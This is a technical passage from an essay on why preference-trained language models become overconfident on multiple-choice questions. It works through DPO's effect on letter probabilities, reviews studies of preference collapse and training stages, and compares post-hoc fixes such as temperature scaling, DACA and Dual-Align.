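The reduction also gives a way to calibrate a four-option model for each letter. The experimenter takes the held-out questions on which the model chose A, marks each answer right or wrong, fits any binary calibration method to the results, and then does the same for B, C and D. The model's choices and accuracy stay the same. Gupta and Ramdas use histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. If every bin holds at least $k$ held-out examples, the expected error is at most $\sqrt{1/(2k)}$, which is 0.05 when $k = 200$.

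More classes mean fewer examples for each. On CIFAR-100, with 5,000 held-out images for 100 classes, the method raised one network's top-label error from 0.118 to 0.143. Gupta and Ramdas suspect that the network predicted some classes too rarely to calibrate them.

Calibrating each class separately, as cw-ECE requires, can produce probabilities that don't add up to 1. Researchers usually rescale them so that they do. For one network on CIFAR-10, binning lowered the cw-ECE from 0.0046 to 0.0028, but rescaling afterwards raised it to 0.0050, slightly worse than no correction. With two classes, one can avoid rescaling by calibrating one probability and subtracting it from 1 to get the other.

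### An algorithm that needs two options

One of Xiao and colleagues' proofs applies only to binary choices, as they acknowledge in an appendix. It guarantees the convergence of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm they use to estimate calibrated option confidences. The algorithm alternates between estimating unknown quantities from the current model and updating the model to fit them. Their method for retraining an overconfident model then penalises the distance between the model's option confidences and the calibrated estimates.

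The algorithm groups questions by top confidence and uses the accuracy in each group as the target for the top option. If that accuracy is 0.6 and there are only two options, the other option's target must be 0.4. With four options, the remaining three share the 0.4, and the group's accuracy does not determine how. The shares could be 0.4, 0 and 0, or 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Xiao and colleagues set them with a formula that keeps the options in the model's order. In the simpler of two versions, no remaining option's target can be more than twice another's, even if there is good reason to rule one of them out.

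The guarantee would not cover the experiments even with two options, because it also requires that the distance be cross-entropy and that the algorithm adjust the probabilities directly. The experiments use mean squared error and adjust the weights of a neural network.

### Calibrated pairs, overconfident answers

To see whether the mismatch between two classes and four causes overconfidence, we can train a model with DPO on pairs of exam answers. Suppose the model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and the answer is A on 40% of them and B, C and D on 20% each, so the true chances are $p=(0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$. Each question gets a preference pair in which the chosen response is the correct letter and the rejected response is a random wrong one. The calculation that follows uses only the formulas published by Rafailov and colleagues, but they do not report its result.

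A beats B when A is correct and B is the wrong letter drawn, which happens on 0.4 × 1/3 of the questions. B beats A on 0.2 × 1/3 of them, so A wins a pair of A and B with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.667. In general, letter $i$ beats letter $j$ with odds of $p_i/p_j$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of $\log p_j$ for letter $j$.

The DPO loss is lowest when every pair probability equals the true one, which requires

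$$\beta\,[\Delta(i)-\Delta(j)]=\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}.$$

Writing out $\Delta$ and solving for the model gives

$$\pi_\theta(j\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(j\mid x)\;p_j^{\,1/\beta}.$$

The RLHF objective has the same best solution if the reward model has learned these rewards exactly.

Suppose the reference model gives each letter 25% and $\beta=0.1$, so the exponent is 10. A is twice as likely as any other letter to be the answer, and $2^{10}=1024$, so the model's four probabilities are in the ratio 1024 : 1 : 1 : 1. Its confidence in A is 1024/1027, or 99.7%, but A is correct 40% of the time. The model's pair probabilities are still perfectly calibrated, at 0.667 for A against any other letter and 0.5 for any two of the others.

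Training settles there because the loss gradient from each comparison is proportional to the pair probability the model gave the losing response. At the optimum, two thirds of the A–B pairs push A up with a weight of 1/3, and the other third push it down with a weight of 2/3. These effects cancel, even though the model now gives A 1,024 times the probability of B.

A temperature of 10 restores $p$ exactly. Dividing the logits by 10 takes the tenth root of each probability, up to normalization, which turns the ratio 1024 : 1 : 1 : 1 back into 2 : 1 : 1 : 1.

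The same thing happens on an exam with two options. If A is right on two thirds of the questions and B on one third, the pair probability is again 0.667, but the model gives A a confidence of 1024/1025, or 99.9%. The gap in this example comes from $\beta$, not from the number of classes, because the pair probability multiplies the change in log-probability by $\beta$, whereas option confidence uses the probabilities directly.

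The confidence in A on the four-option exam varies with $\beta$ and with the reference model, although the pair probability for A against B is 0.667 in every case:

| $\beta$ | Reference gives 25% to each letter | Reference is already calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

With an uninformed reference, $\beta=1$ gives a calibrated model and larger values make it underconfident. A calibrated reference is more worrying, because pretrained models are often well calibrated. Such a model already gives A twice the probability of B. But the pair probability depends only on changes from the reference, so the loss makes the model learn the same preference a second time, and no finite $\beta$ leaves it calibrated.

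With a calibrated reference, the right temperature at $\beta=0.1$ is 11 instead of 10. For other references, a single temperature may not be enough. The exact correction computes $\beta\Delta(j)$ for each letter and converts the four scores into probabilities. This removes the influence of the reference and returns $p$. Training on pairs alone can therefore teach a model all four probabilities, but recovering them this way requires the reference model.

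The example also bears on preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues measure a model's relative preference by the ratio $\pi(y_w)/(\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l))$, which is not the pair probability. For A and B, that ratio is 0.999, while the true share is 0.667. By this measure the model has collapsed, even though it minimises the DPO loss perfectly.

Some of this concentration is intended. Rafailov and colleagues note that a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold, but not assert it in half of its answers. A model that always answers A gets 40% of these questions right, while one that picks letters in proportion to $p$ gets 28%. Always answering A becomes a problem when someone reads the model's probability for A as the chance that A is correct.

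### Comparing more than two responses

If the number of classes in training were the cause, comparing all four letters at once should help. The Plackett–Luce model makes this possible, and Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO works with it too. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

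DPO replaces each reward with $\beta\Delta$. An exam question reveals only the first choice, the correct letter, so the loss keeps only the first factor. It becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{\beta\Delta(c)}}{\sum_{j\in\{A,B,C,D\}}e^{\beta\Delta(j)}},$$

where $c$ is the correct letter. This is ordinary log loss with four classes, and it is lowest when the four implied probabilities equal $p$. The solution is again proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and the uniform reference, the model is 99.7% confident in A, exactly as before. Each question now compares the correct letter with all three wrong ones, so training may need fewer questions, but it arrives at the same place.

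This agreement depends on preferences fitting the Plackett–Luce model. Exam answers fit it by construction, but human rankings may not, and then the number of responses in each comparison can change what the model learns. In the example adapted from Thies and colleagues, people split evenly on every pair of three responses, but one sixth of them put response 2 first and five twelfths put each of the others first. Training on pairs would give all three responses equal scores. Training on first choices would give responses 1 and 3 each odds of 2.5 to 1 over response 2, which $\beta=0.1$ turns into about 9,500 to 1.

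### Assumptions behind the example

The calculation assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss. If training stops early, when the initially uniform model has raised A to only 20 times the probability of each other letter, the confidence in A is 20/23, or 87%, but the pair probability is only 0.57, still below the true 0.667. The model is then overconfident in its answer and underconfident about the pair. A regulariser that softens pair probabilities, such as label smoothing, would reduce the first error but worsen the second.

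With too much training, the model can also overfit, the way Guo and colleagues found image networks do. If it can tell the questions apart and memorise them, each pair has a single winner, and training can push both the pair probability and the confidence in the answer towards 1.

The example also assumes that the responses are letters and that the correct one always wins. Real preference data mostly consist of long responses that people judged partly by taste, so the optimum need not reflect the chance that a response is correct. Long responses also spread the change in probability over many tokens. To make one letter 1,024 times as likely as another, training must change the difference in their log-probabilities by 6.9, all at one token. Over a 300-token response, the same change averages about 0.02 per token.

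Pairs of long responses also don't determine the rest of the distribution. The loss depends only on the difference between $\Delta(y_w)$ and $\Delta(y_l)$, so training can lower the probability of both responses as long as it lowers the rejected one more. This does no harm on the exam, because the pairs cover all four letters and option confidence rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With long responses, the lost probability can go to text that no annotator has compared with anything.

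A temperature of $1/\beta$ therefore has no special justification for a model trained on ordinary preference data. Such training changes the model's confidence in A, B, C or D only because the model uses the same weights for exam answers and longer responses, and the loss formula does not determine the size of that change.

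## Does preference training cause the overconfidence?

The exam example shows that DPO can make a model overconfident about answer letters. Most preference data contain no letters, however, so only experiments can show whether ordinary preference training has the same effect. Xiao and colleagues argue that it does, and they trace the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours the chosen response by more than people do:

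$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}>P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x).$$

Xiao and colleagues claim that the collapse extends to new pairs of responses and then to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

Their evidence for the last step is that aligned models are overconfident on exams. They do not check whether the models that collapse most on response pairs are also the most overconfident about answer letters. The exam results would look the same if the overconfidence came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training on example responses that precedes the preference stage.

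### Where the idea of preference collapse comes from

The term comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, which attributes the effect to a different cause. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained with RLHF reproduces the preference probabilities of its reward model. In general it does not, even if the reward model is perfect, because the KL penalty also ties the language model to the reference model. With $\beta=1$, the trained model's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by the reward model's odds.

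Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges. If the reference model's odds are 4 to 1 for apples, the trained model's odds will be 9.3 to 1, so it will choose apples 90% of the time. If the reference model's odds are 4 to 1 for oranges, the trained model will choose apples only 37% of the time, even though most people prefer them. In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the reference model gives one response nearly all the probability and RLHF cannot undo it. This mechanism preserves an imbalance that existed before preference training. Because it can also favour the response that most people reject, it does not always produce the inequality in the 2025 paper.

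In the 2024 experiments, when two responses to the same prompt were compared, the reference models' relative probability for one of them was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that response length is responsible, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a response of 100 tokens is 87 times as likely as one of 120.

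Answer letters have no such length effect, and pretrained models often give them sensible probabilities, so the extreme form of the 2024 mechanism has no obvious counterpart on an exam. A milder form does have one, because multiplying the odds counts the reference model's knowledge twice, as in the exam example with a calibrated reference model.

In the 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues also tested a remedy. They replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards diverse output, except on responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. The average KL divergence between the language model's pair preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The KL penalty thus seems to cause part of the mismatch on response pairs, but the experiment did not include exam questions.

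### Single labels and the preference loss

Single labels can lead more directly to the 2025 inequality. When a pair has only one label, its DPO loss keeps falling as the pair probability approaches 1, from 0.36 at a probability of 0.7 to 0.01 at 0.99. Only similar pairs with the opposite label can keep the probability down, so a model that memorises its training pairs can assign probabilities far above the human share.

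This explains collapse on the training pairs, but not why confidence in answer letters should change. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) offers a broader argument. Pretraining and SFT minimise log loss on the text itself, so the model's output probabilities approach the frequencies in the data. DPO also maximises a likelihood, but that of the recorded preferences. It fits the probability that one output in a pair is preferred to the other, without fixing the absolute probability of either. Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO must push the model towards overconfidence to predict preferences accurately.

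The premise is right, but the conclusion is too strong. In the exam example, DPO fits the pair probabilities perfectly but can still leave the model overconfident, calibrated or underconfident, depending on $\beta$ and the reference model. The argument about SFT also has a gap, because matching the frequencies in a set of conversations does not guarantee calibrated answers on a medical exam.

Xie and colleagues tested their argument on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model. They trained separate copies on the same seven tasks with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For classification tasks, they took confidence from the label probabilities. For open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The table gives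 averages over the seven tasks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but both lowered the ECE. The only measure that got worse was the AUROC after DPO. Xie and colleagues attribute DPO's lower ECE to its higher accuracy. That could explain the results on the four classification tasks, where accuracy rose by more than the ECE fell, but not the result on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. There, the ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172 even though accuracy fell by a percentage point.

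The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, which also makes this a poor test of whether DPO causes overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the model's average confidence was 98% and its accuracy was 78%. DPO raised the average confidence to 99%, with almost no room to go higher. The experiment shows that DPO failed to repair an overconfident model, while SFT on exam answers largely succeeded. For the classification tasks, each DPO pair also matched a correct label with a random wrong one, as in the exam example, so the results do not involve human preferences between long responses.

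### Separating the answer from its format

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, tried to find out which part of alignment training harms calibration. They compared pretrained Llama models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the aligned models Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat on seven tasks. Every aligned model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its pretrained counterpart. In larger models, the difference in accuracy shrank or reversed, but the difference in calibration remained.

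Their explanation distinguishes two uncertainties. Answer uncertainty concerns which option is right, and format uncertainty concerns how the response begins, for instance with a letter or with "Let's think step by step". If $F$ stands for the format, the probability of a response is the product of the two:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x,F)\;\pi_\theta(F\mid x).$$

He and colleagues had the models answer in the form "(A)" so that two quantities could be measured separately. The probability of the opening parenthesis shows how likely a model is to start with a choice, and the letter probabilities after it show the model's confidence in each option. For example, if a pretrained model opens with a parenthesis 40% of the time and then gives A a probability of 0.75, its confidence in A is 0.75, even though the whole answer "(A" has a probability of only 0.30.

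Pretrained models looked underconfident when they had to answer with only a letter and saw no examples, because they rarely began their answers with a letter. With five solved examples in the prompt, they used the right format and their confidence was well calibrated. Aligned models were overconfident with or without examples, so an unfamiliar format could not be the cause.

He and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-1 7B on an artificial task in six ways. Each question named an English word and asked which of four options matched it. Before training, the model answered 70% of these questions correctly. In the DPO schemes, the preferred format was "(A)" and the rejected format was "It's (A)". They then tested calibration on MMLU, which is unrelated to the artificial task.

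| Scheme | What the training targets | Calibration on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-Format | The opening parenthesis | Close to the pretrained model with examples |
| SFT-Choice | The letter | Overconfident |
| SFT-Mixed | Both | Overconfident |
| DPO-Format | Same letter, different format | Close to the pretrained model with examples |
| DPO-Choice | Different letter, same format | Most overconfident |
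| DPO-Mixed | Different letter and format | Overconfident |

In this experiment, the preference loss was neither necessary nor sufficient for overconfidence, because SFT on letters caused it without any comparisons and DPO on formats did not cause it. He and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence comes mainly from changes to answer uncertainty, and that common alignment methods cause these changes by training a model on correct answers and preferred formats at once. They present the schemes only as a proof of concept, since nobody knows how to separate the two uncertainties in open-ended conversation.

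Even so, DPO on letters did the most harm, which suggests that the preference loss can aggravate the problem. The results also support part of the carry-over claim. Each artificial question has a certain answer, so near-total confidence is appropriate there, and the training spread that confidence to unrelated exam questions. However, these schemes only test whether confidence spreads between letter answers, while Xiao and colleagues' claim requires it to spread from long responses to letter answers.

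### Comparing training stages

For evidence from ordinary preference data, He and colleagues followed two public models through their training and tested them on MMLU at each stage. The results differed:

- In the Alpaca-Farm pipeline, which trains Llama-1 7B with SFT and then with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, confidence rose at both stages.
- In the pipeline that turns Mistral 7B into the chat model Zephyr, confidence stayed flat during SFT and rose sharply during DPO. The SFT version of Mistral was the only aligned model in the study that kept the calibration of its pretrained version.

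The Zephyr result is the best evidence here that preference training causes overconfidence, because SFT left calibration intact and DPO on conversations then raised confidence in exam answers. The Alpaca-Farm result suggests that both SFT and preference training contribute. Neither comparison separates the effect of the preference loss from the effects of the data and extra training that come with it, and two pipelines are too few to show which pattern is typical.

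The overconfidence of Vicuna-7B, one of the four models in the 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues, seems to come from SFT. They report a conf-ECE of 0.142 for the model and describe it as "aligned via RLHF", but their appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared online, and does not mention preference comparisons. If that description is complete, a preference loss did not cause the model's overconfidence. Preferences could still have had an indirect influence, since the shared conversations were with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

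Another of their measurements fits this reading. Using the public UltraFeedback dataset, they counted how often each model gave the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. The three DPO models did so on 71–75% of pairs and Vicuna on 23%. Differences in length may partly explain Vicuna's low figure, but the model shows no general tendency to favour preferred responses and is still overconfident on exams. The DPO models have higher errors, from 0.156 to 0.201, but they started from different pretrained models, so the difference does not measure the effect of DPO.

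The choice of models also weakens the claim that poor calibration is "a universal issue" among aligned models. Xiao and colleagues say they picked these four partly because each was notably badly calibrated. They left out the official Llama-3.1-8B, which showed "decent calibration performance" in their tests, and instead used a version that the Allen Institute for AI had aligned with DPO. They do not state whether they tested Meta's base model or its instruction-tuned one. Good calibration would be unsurprising in the base model, but in the instruction-tuned model it would be a counterexample to their claim.

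A wider survey, *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024), found that the answer depends on how calibration is measured. Oh and Hwang compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families, without examples in the prompt. When they scored each option by summing the logits of its full text, ECE fell after alignment in several cases, including OLMo-7B on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag and Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. In those same cases, static calibration error, which includes every option as cw-ECE does, rose or barely changed.

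They also tried scoring each option by its least likely token, because options often share most of their text. Measured this way, static calibration error fell by about 6% for Mistral-7B on two tasks and by 1–3% for Llama-3-8B. The error rose for every model on every task only when they read confidence from the answer letters.

Oh and Hwang conclude that alignment consistently harms calibration under strict conditions. They chose those conditions after looser ones gave mixed results, but they have good reasons for the choice, since letters do not overlap and the metric covers all the options. Their result agrees with those of He and colleagues for the lettered format, but it is weaker evidence about a model's confidence in the text of an answer. The order of the models was also stable, with OLMo-7B showing the largest relative increase on every task and Qwen2-72B the smallest. Oh and Hwang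 attribute this mainly to differences in alignment data and algorithms. They compared only the first and last stages, so they cannot say whether SFT or preference training was responsible.

### Reinforcement learning without human preferences

Reinforcement learning itself may make models overconfident, whatever RLHF's reward model has learned. Two recent studies tested reinforcement learning with rewards that do not depend on human preferences. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares SFT and GRPO from the same Qwen3 models. GRPO raised accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while SFT gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. The paper attributes GRPO's overconfidence to the reasoning the models produce before they answer. Nearly all of it already ended in a confident final token, so GRPO had few cautious attempts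 to reinforce.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports the opposite for a different reward. The model predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and its reward is the log-likelihood of what happened, a proper scoring rule. On synthetic data, PPO reached an ECE of 0.005. Standard GRPO reached 0.239, but removing its usual division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards reduced the error to 0.002. The same pattern appeared on data from a gene-editing experiment, with errors of 0.038 for PPO and 0.292 for standard GRPO.

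Whether reinforcement learning causes overconfidence depends on the details of the algorithm and on whether the reward penalises false confidence. An ordinary reward model scores only the text of a response, so a correct answer gets the same score whether the language model gave it a probability of 0.5 or 0.99.

### An experiment that would isolate the preference loss

A clean test would train two copies of the same SFT model. One would receive DPO on ordinary human comparisons. The other would receive more SFT on only the chosen responses from those comparisons, for the same number of steps. Both copies would learn from the same preferred text, so if confidence in the answer letter rose more under DPO, the comparison with rejected responses would probably be the cause.

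A third copy would receive DPO on the same pairs, with a coin toss deciding each winner. These labels contain no preference to learn, so any rise in confidence would come from memorising single labels or from another side effect of training. Training a fourth copy on ten human labels per pair would show whether including the full range of disagreement prevents the rise. Researchers would need to repeat the DPO runs with several values of $\beta$. They would also need to test every copy with the same prompt on exam questions outside the training data, and report both log loss and ECE.

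Testing whether preference collapse carries over to answer letters requires tracking both during training. At regular points, researchers could compare the model's relative preference on new response pairs with the share of a large group of annotators who prefer the same response, and record the model's confidence in answer letters. If Xiao and colleagues are right, models should become overconfident about letters as their preferences collapse, and preventing the collapse should prevent the overconfidence. A second experiment, based on the work of He and colleagues, would remove every training pair whose two responses give different answers to a factual question. If the overconfidence then disappeared, the cause would be training on answers, and a remedy aimed at preference collapse in general would not address it.

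## Correcting confidence after alignment without retraining

If an aligned model behaves as its developer wants but its confidence is poorly calibrated, the developer can correct the confidence without changing the model. Dividing the letter logits by a temperature when computing confidence, but not when generating text, leaves the model's responses unchanged. It also keeps the options in the same order, so accuracy cannot fall. The correction requires only the final model and some questions with known answers, which can come from the task where people will use the confidence. A correction made during preference training, by contrast, has to work for every later use of the model.

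A single temperature should also correct much of the miscalibration. In the DPO exam example, a temperature of $1/\beta$ recovers the true chances exactly if the reference model is uninformed, and Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the calibration of a real RLHF model with a temperature of 2.5.

### Fitting a temperature

Guo and colleagues choose the temperature that minimises log loss on $N$ held-out questions with known answers:

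$$T^*=\arg\min_{T>0}\;-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \hat q_{c_i}(x_i;T),$$

where $c_i$ is the correct letter for question $x_i$ and $\hat q$ is the softened probability. The loss has only one minimum, so a simple numerical search will find it.

Suppose an aligned model gives its chosen letter 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each on 100 held-out questions, and 70 of its answers are right. Four candidate temperatures give these results:

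| Temperature | Confidence | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.97 | 1.40 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 7% |
| 2.35 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 10% |

The best temperature is 2.35, which brings the confidence down to the accuracy. The 30 wrong answers stay wrong.

A single temperature also can't repair errors that differ between questions. Suppose that 50 of the 100 questions are about anatomy, where the model gets 90% right, and 50 are about law, where it gets 50% right. At a temperature of 2.35, its confidence is 0.70 on all of them. The ECE is still zero, but the model is now underconfident by 20 points in anatomy and overconfident by 20 points in law. Separate temperatures of 1.39 and 4.16 would correct the confidence in both subjects and lower the log loss from 0.94 to 0.84. That works only if the user can tell in advance what kind of question each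 one is. Temperatures can also fail on subjects outside the data used to fit them.

### Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression

Other post-hoc methods replace the temperature with a more flexible map from the model's confidence to the chance that its answer is right. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) compared temperature scaling with three of these methods on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

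Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, $\sigma(as+b)$, to the model's score $s$. The constant $a$ stretches or compresses the scores and $b$ shifts them all. Beta calibration applies a similar curve to a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1:

$$g(p)=\sigma\bigl(a\ln p-b\ln(1-p)+c\bigr).$$

With separate constants for $p$ and $1-p$, the correction can be stronger at one end of the scale than at the other. If $a=b$, the formula reduces to Platt scaling of the log-odds.

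Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve and requires only that the corrected confidence never fall as the original rises. For example, if answers at confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are right 50%, 60%, 54% and 70% of the time, the middle two accuracies are out of order. Isotonic regression merges those two groups and, if they are equally large, gives both a confidence of 0.57. The method's flexibility makes it easier to overfit a small sample.

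These three methods can also lower confidence below 0.25, the minimum that temperature scaling can reach with four options. If a model is right on only 20% of the questions where its confidence is 0.5, they can lower that confidence to 0.2. However, they don't determine how to divide the remaining 0.8 among the other three letters.

Nikas and colleagues fitted each map on MMLU's validation questions and applied it to the test questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they repeatedly fitted the maps on nine tenths of the questions and applied them to the rest. All four methods substantially reduced a smoothed version of ECE that does not depend on bins. Combining them with fine-tuning often helped further, though the gains were not always additive.

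### Matching the pretrained model without labels

All four methods need correct answers, which are expensive when only an expert can supply them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use a pretrained model's probabilities instead, because pretrained models are usually well calibrated. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), has four steps:

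1. Put the same unlabelled questions to the pretrained and the aligned model, and record the option confidences of both.
2. Keep only the questions on which the two models choose the same letter.
3. Find the temperature that brings the aligned model's probabilities on those questions closest to the pretrained model's.
4. Apply this temperature to all of the aligned model's answers, including those on which the models disagree.

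Closeness here means a low KL divergence, so the loss for a question $x$ is

$$\mathcal L(T;x)=\mathbf 1\{\text{same letter}\}\sum_{j}p_j(x)\log\frac{p_j(x)}{\hat q_j(x;T)},$$

where $p_j$ is the pretrained model's probability for letter $j$, $\hat q_j$ is the aligned model's softened probability, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the models agree and 0 otherwise.

A made-up test of 100 questions shows why disagreements would raise the temperature. On every question, a perfectly calibrated pretrained model gives the four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The aligned model gives its choice 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The models agree on 80 questions, and on the other 20 the aligned model picks the pretrained model's second choice.

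On the 80 agreements, the best temperature is 3.0, which lowers the aligned model's confidence to 0.60. On the 20 disagreements, the pretrained model gives the aligned model's choice a probability of only 0.2. A temperature can't lower the top choice's probability below 0.25, so the best fit is an infinite temperature, which makes all four letters equally likely. If we fit all 100 questions together, the pretrained model's average probability for the aligned model's choice is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. The temperature rises to 3.9 and the confidence falls to 0.52 on every question.

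Whether 0.52 is too low depends on what alignment taught the model. Suppose the aligned model is right on 55 of the 80 shared answers and 11 of the other 20, for an accuracy of 66%. Fitting all the questions leaves it underconfident by 14 points, and DACA by 6. If alignment instead taught it nothing, and it is right on 48 of the shared answers and 4 of the others, its accuracy is 52%. Fitting all the questions then gives the right confidence, and DACA leaves it overconfident by 8 points. Dropping the disagreements therefore makes sense only if alignment tends to improve the answers it changes, which Luo and colleagues say it typically does.

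They also claim to prove that the best temperature for a single question is infinite whenever the pretrained model gives the aligned model's answer a probability below $1/K$. This is true with two options but not always with four. For instance, a finite temperature can fit better if the pretrained model's top answer is a close second for the aligned model. But the general tendency is real. When they fitted Yi-1.5-9B-Chat only on questions where the two models disagreed, the temperature rose to a very high value.

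Luo and colleagues tested DACA on MMLU, fitting a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects. DACA cut the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.68% to 8.60%, while temperature scaling with labels cut it to 9.75%. Labels can do worse here because each subject has few validation questions. With 25 labelled questions and 70% accuracy, for example, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 9 points. The pretrained model supplies four probabilities per question, which carry more information than one right answer.

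The remaining 8.60% may be mostly noise, because some MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions. On a test that small, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly over seven bins would have an ECE of roughly 9% by chance alone. Labelled temperature scaling brought all eleven models tested to between 8.3% and 9.8%, from starting values between 12.9% and 24.9%. Both methods left much smaller errors on the larger MedMCQA test, where DACA lowered the ECE of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 19.8% to 3.5% and labelled temperature scaling lowered it to 3.6%.

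More flexible corrections made little difference. Vector scaling, which adjusts each letter's logit separately, and matrix scaling, which also mixes the letters' logits, left the same Llama model at 3.8% and 3.7% when fitted without labels. Both can also change the model's answer, so neither guarantees that accuracy stays the same.

DACA also worked on three successive versions of Llama-3.1-8B from the Allen Institute for AI:

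| Training after pretraining | ECE before correction | ECE after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 25.1% | 5.4% |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 25.2% | 6.0% |

The uncorrected figures add a third pipeline to the two that He and colleagues followed. In this pipeline, SFT left a sizeable calibration error, DPO added ten points to it, and the last stage added almost nothing. One temperature removed most of the error at every stage, so DPO mostly added a fairly uniform sharpening.

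Luo and colleagues also report that, after DACA, a model that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold is more accurate on the questions it answers. Part of this gain is automatic, because DACA lowers the model's confidence and so leaves fewer questions above any given threshold. A fairer test would compare the model's accuracy before and after DACA when it answers the same number of questions.

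### Comparing the models layer by layer

DACA does not use the questions on which the models disagree. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dual-Align, which uses those questions as well by examining the internals of both models. It still produces a single temperature.

A language model builds up its answer through a stack of layers. Applying the model's final output step to the state after an earlier layer gives provisional probabilities for the four answer letters. The two models' provisional probabilities stay close throughout when their final answers agree, but split sharply at an intermediate layer when they disagree.

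For each question, Dual-Align finds the layer with the largest jump in divergence between the models. From there on, it takes the logit of the predicted letter at each layer, converts these logits into weights that add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the weights. It then looks for a temperature that brings the aligned model's entropy close to the pretrained model's. The full loss for a question is

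$$\mathcal L=(1-w)\,\mathcal L_{\text{conf}}+w\,\mathcal L_{\text{process}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{conf}}$ is the KL divergence between the models' final probabilities, $\mathcal L_{\text{process}}$ is the squared difference in entropy, and $w$ is the size of the jump. Questions on which the models part ways sharply thus count mainly through the entropy.

The table gives the ECE of three aligned models on two tests, with 30% of each test used for fitting and the rest for evaluation.

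| Model and test | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B, MMLU | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 16.9% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MedMCQA | 26.9% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B, MedMCQA | 37.1% | 26.9% | 12.9% | 6.9% |

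Dual-Align beats DACA in every row, by a wide margin for Gemma. With larger labelled sets than in the 2025 experiments, ordinary temperature scaling matches or beats Dual-Align in all but one row, where it trails by a tenth of a point.

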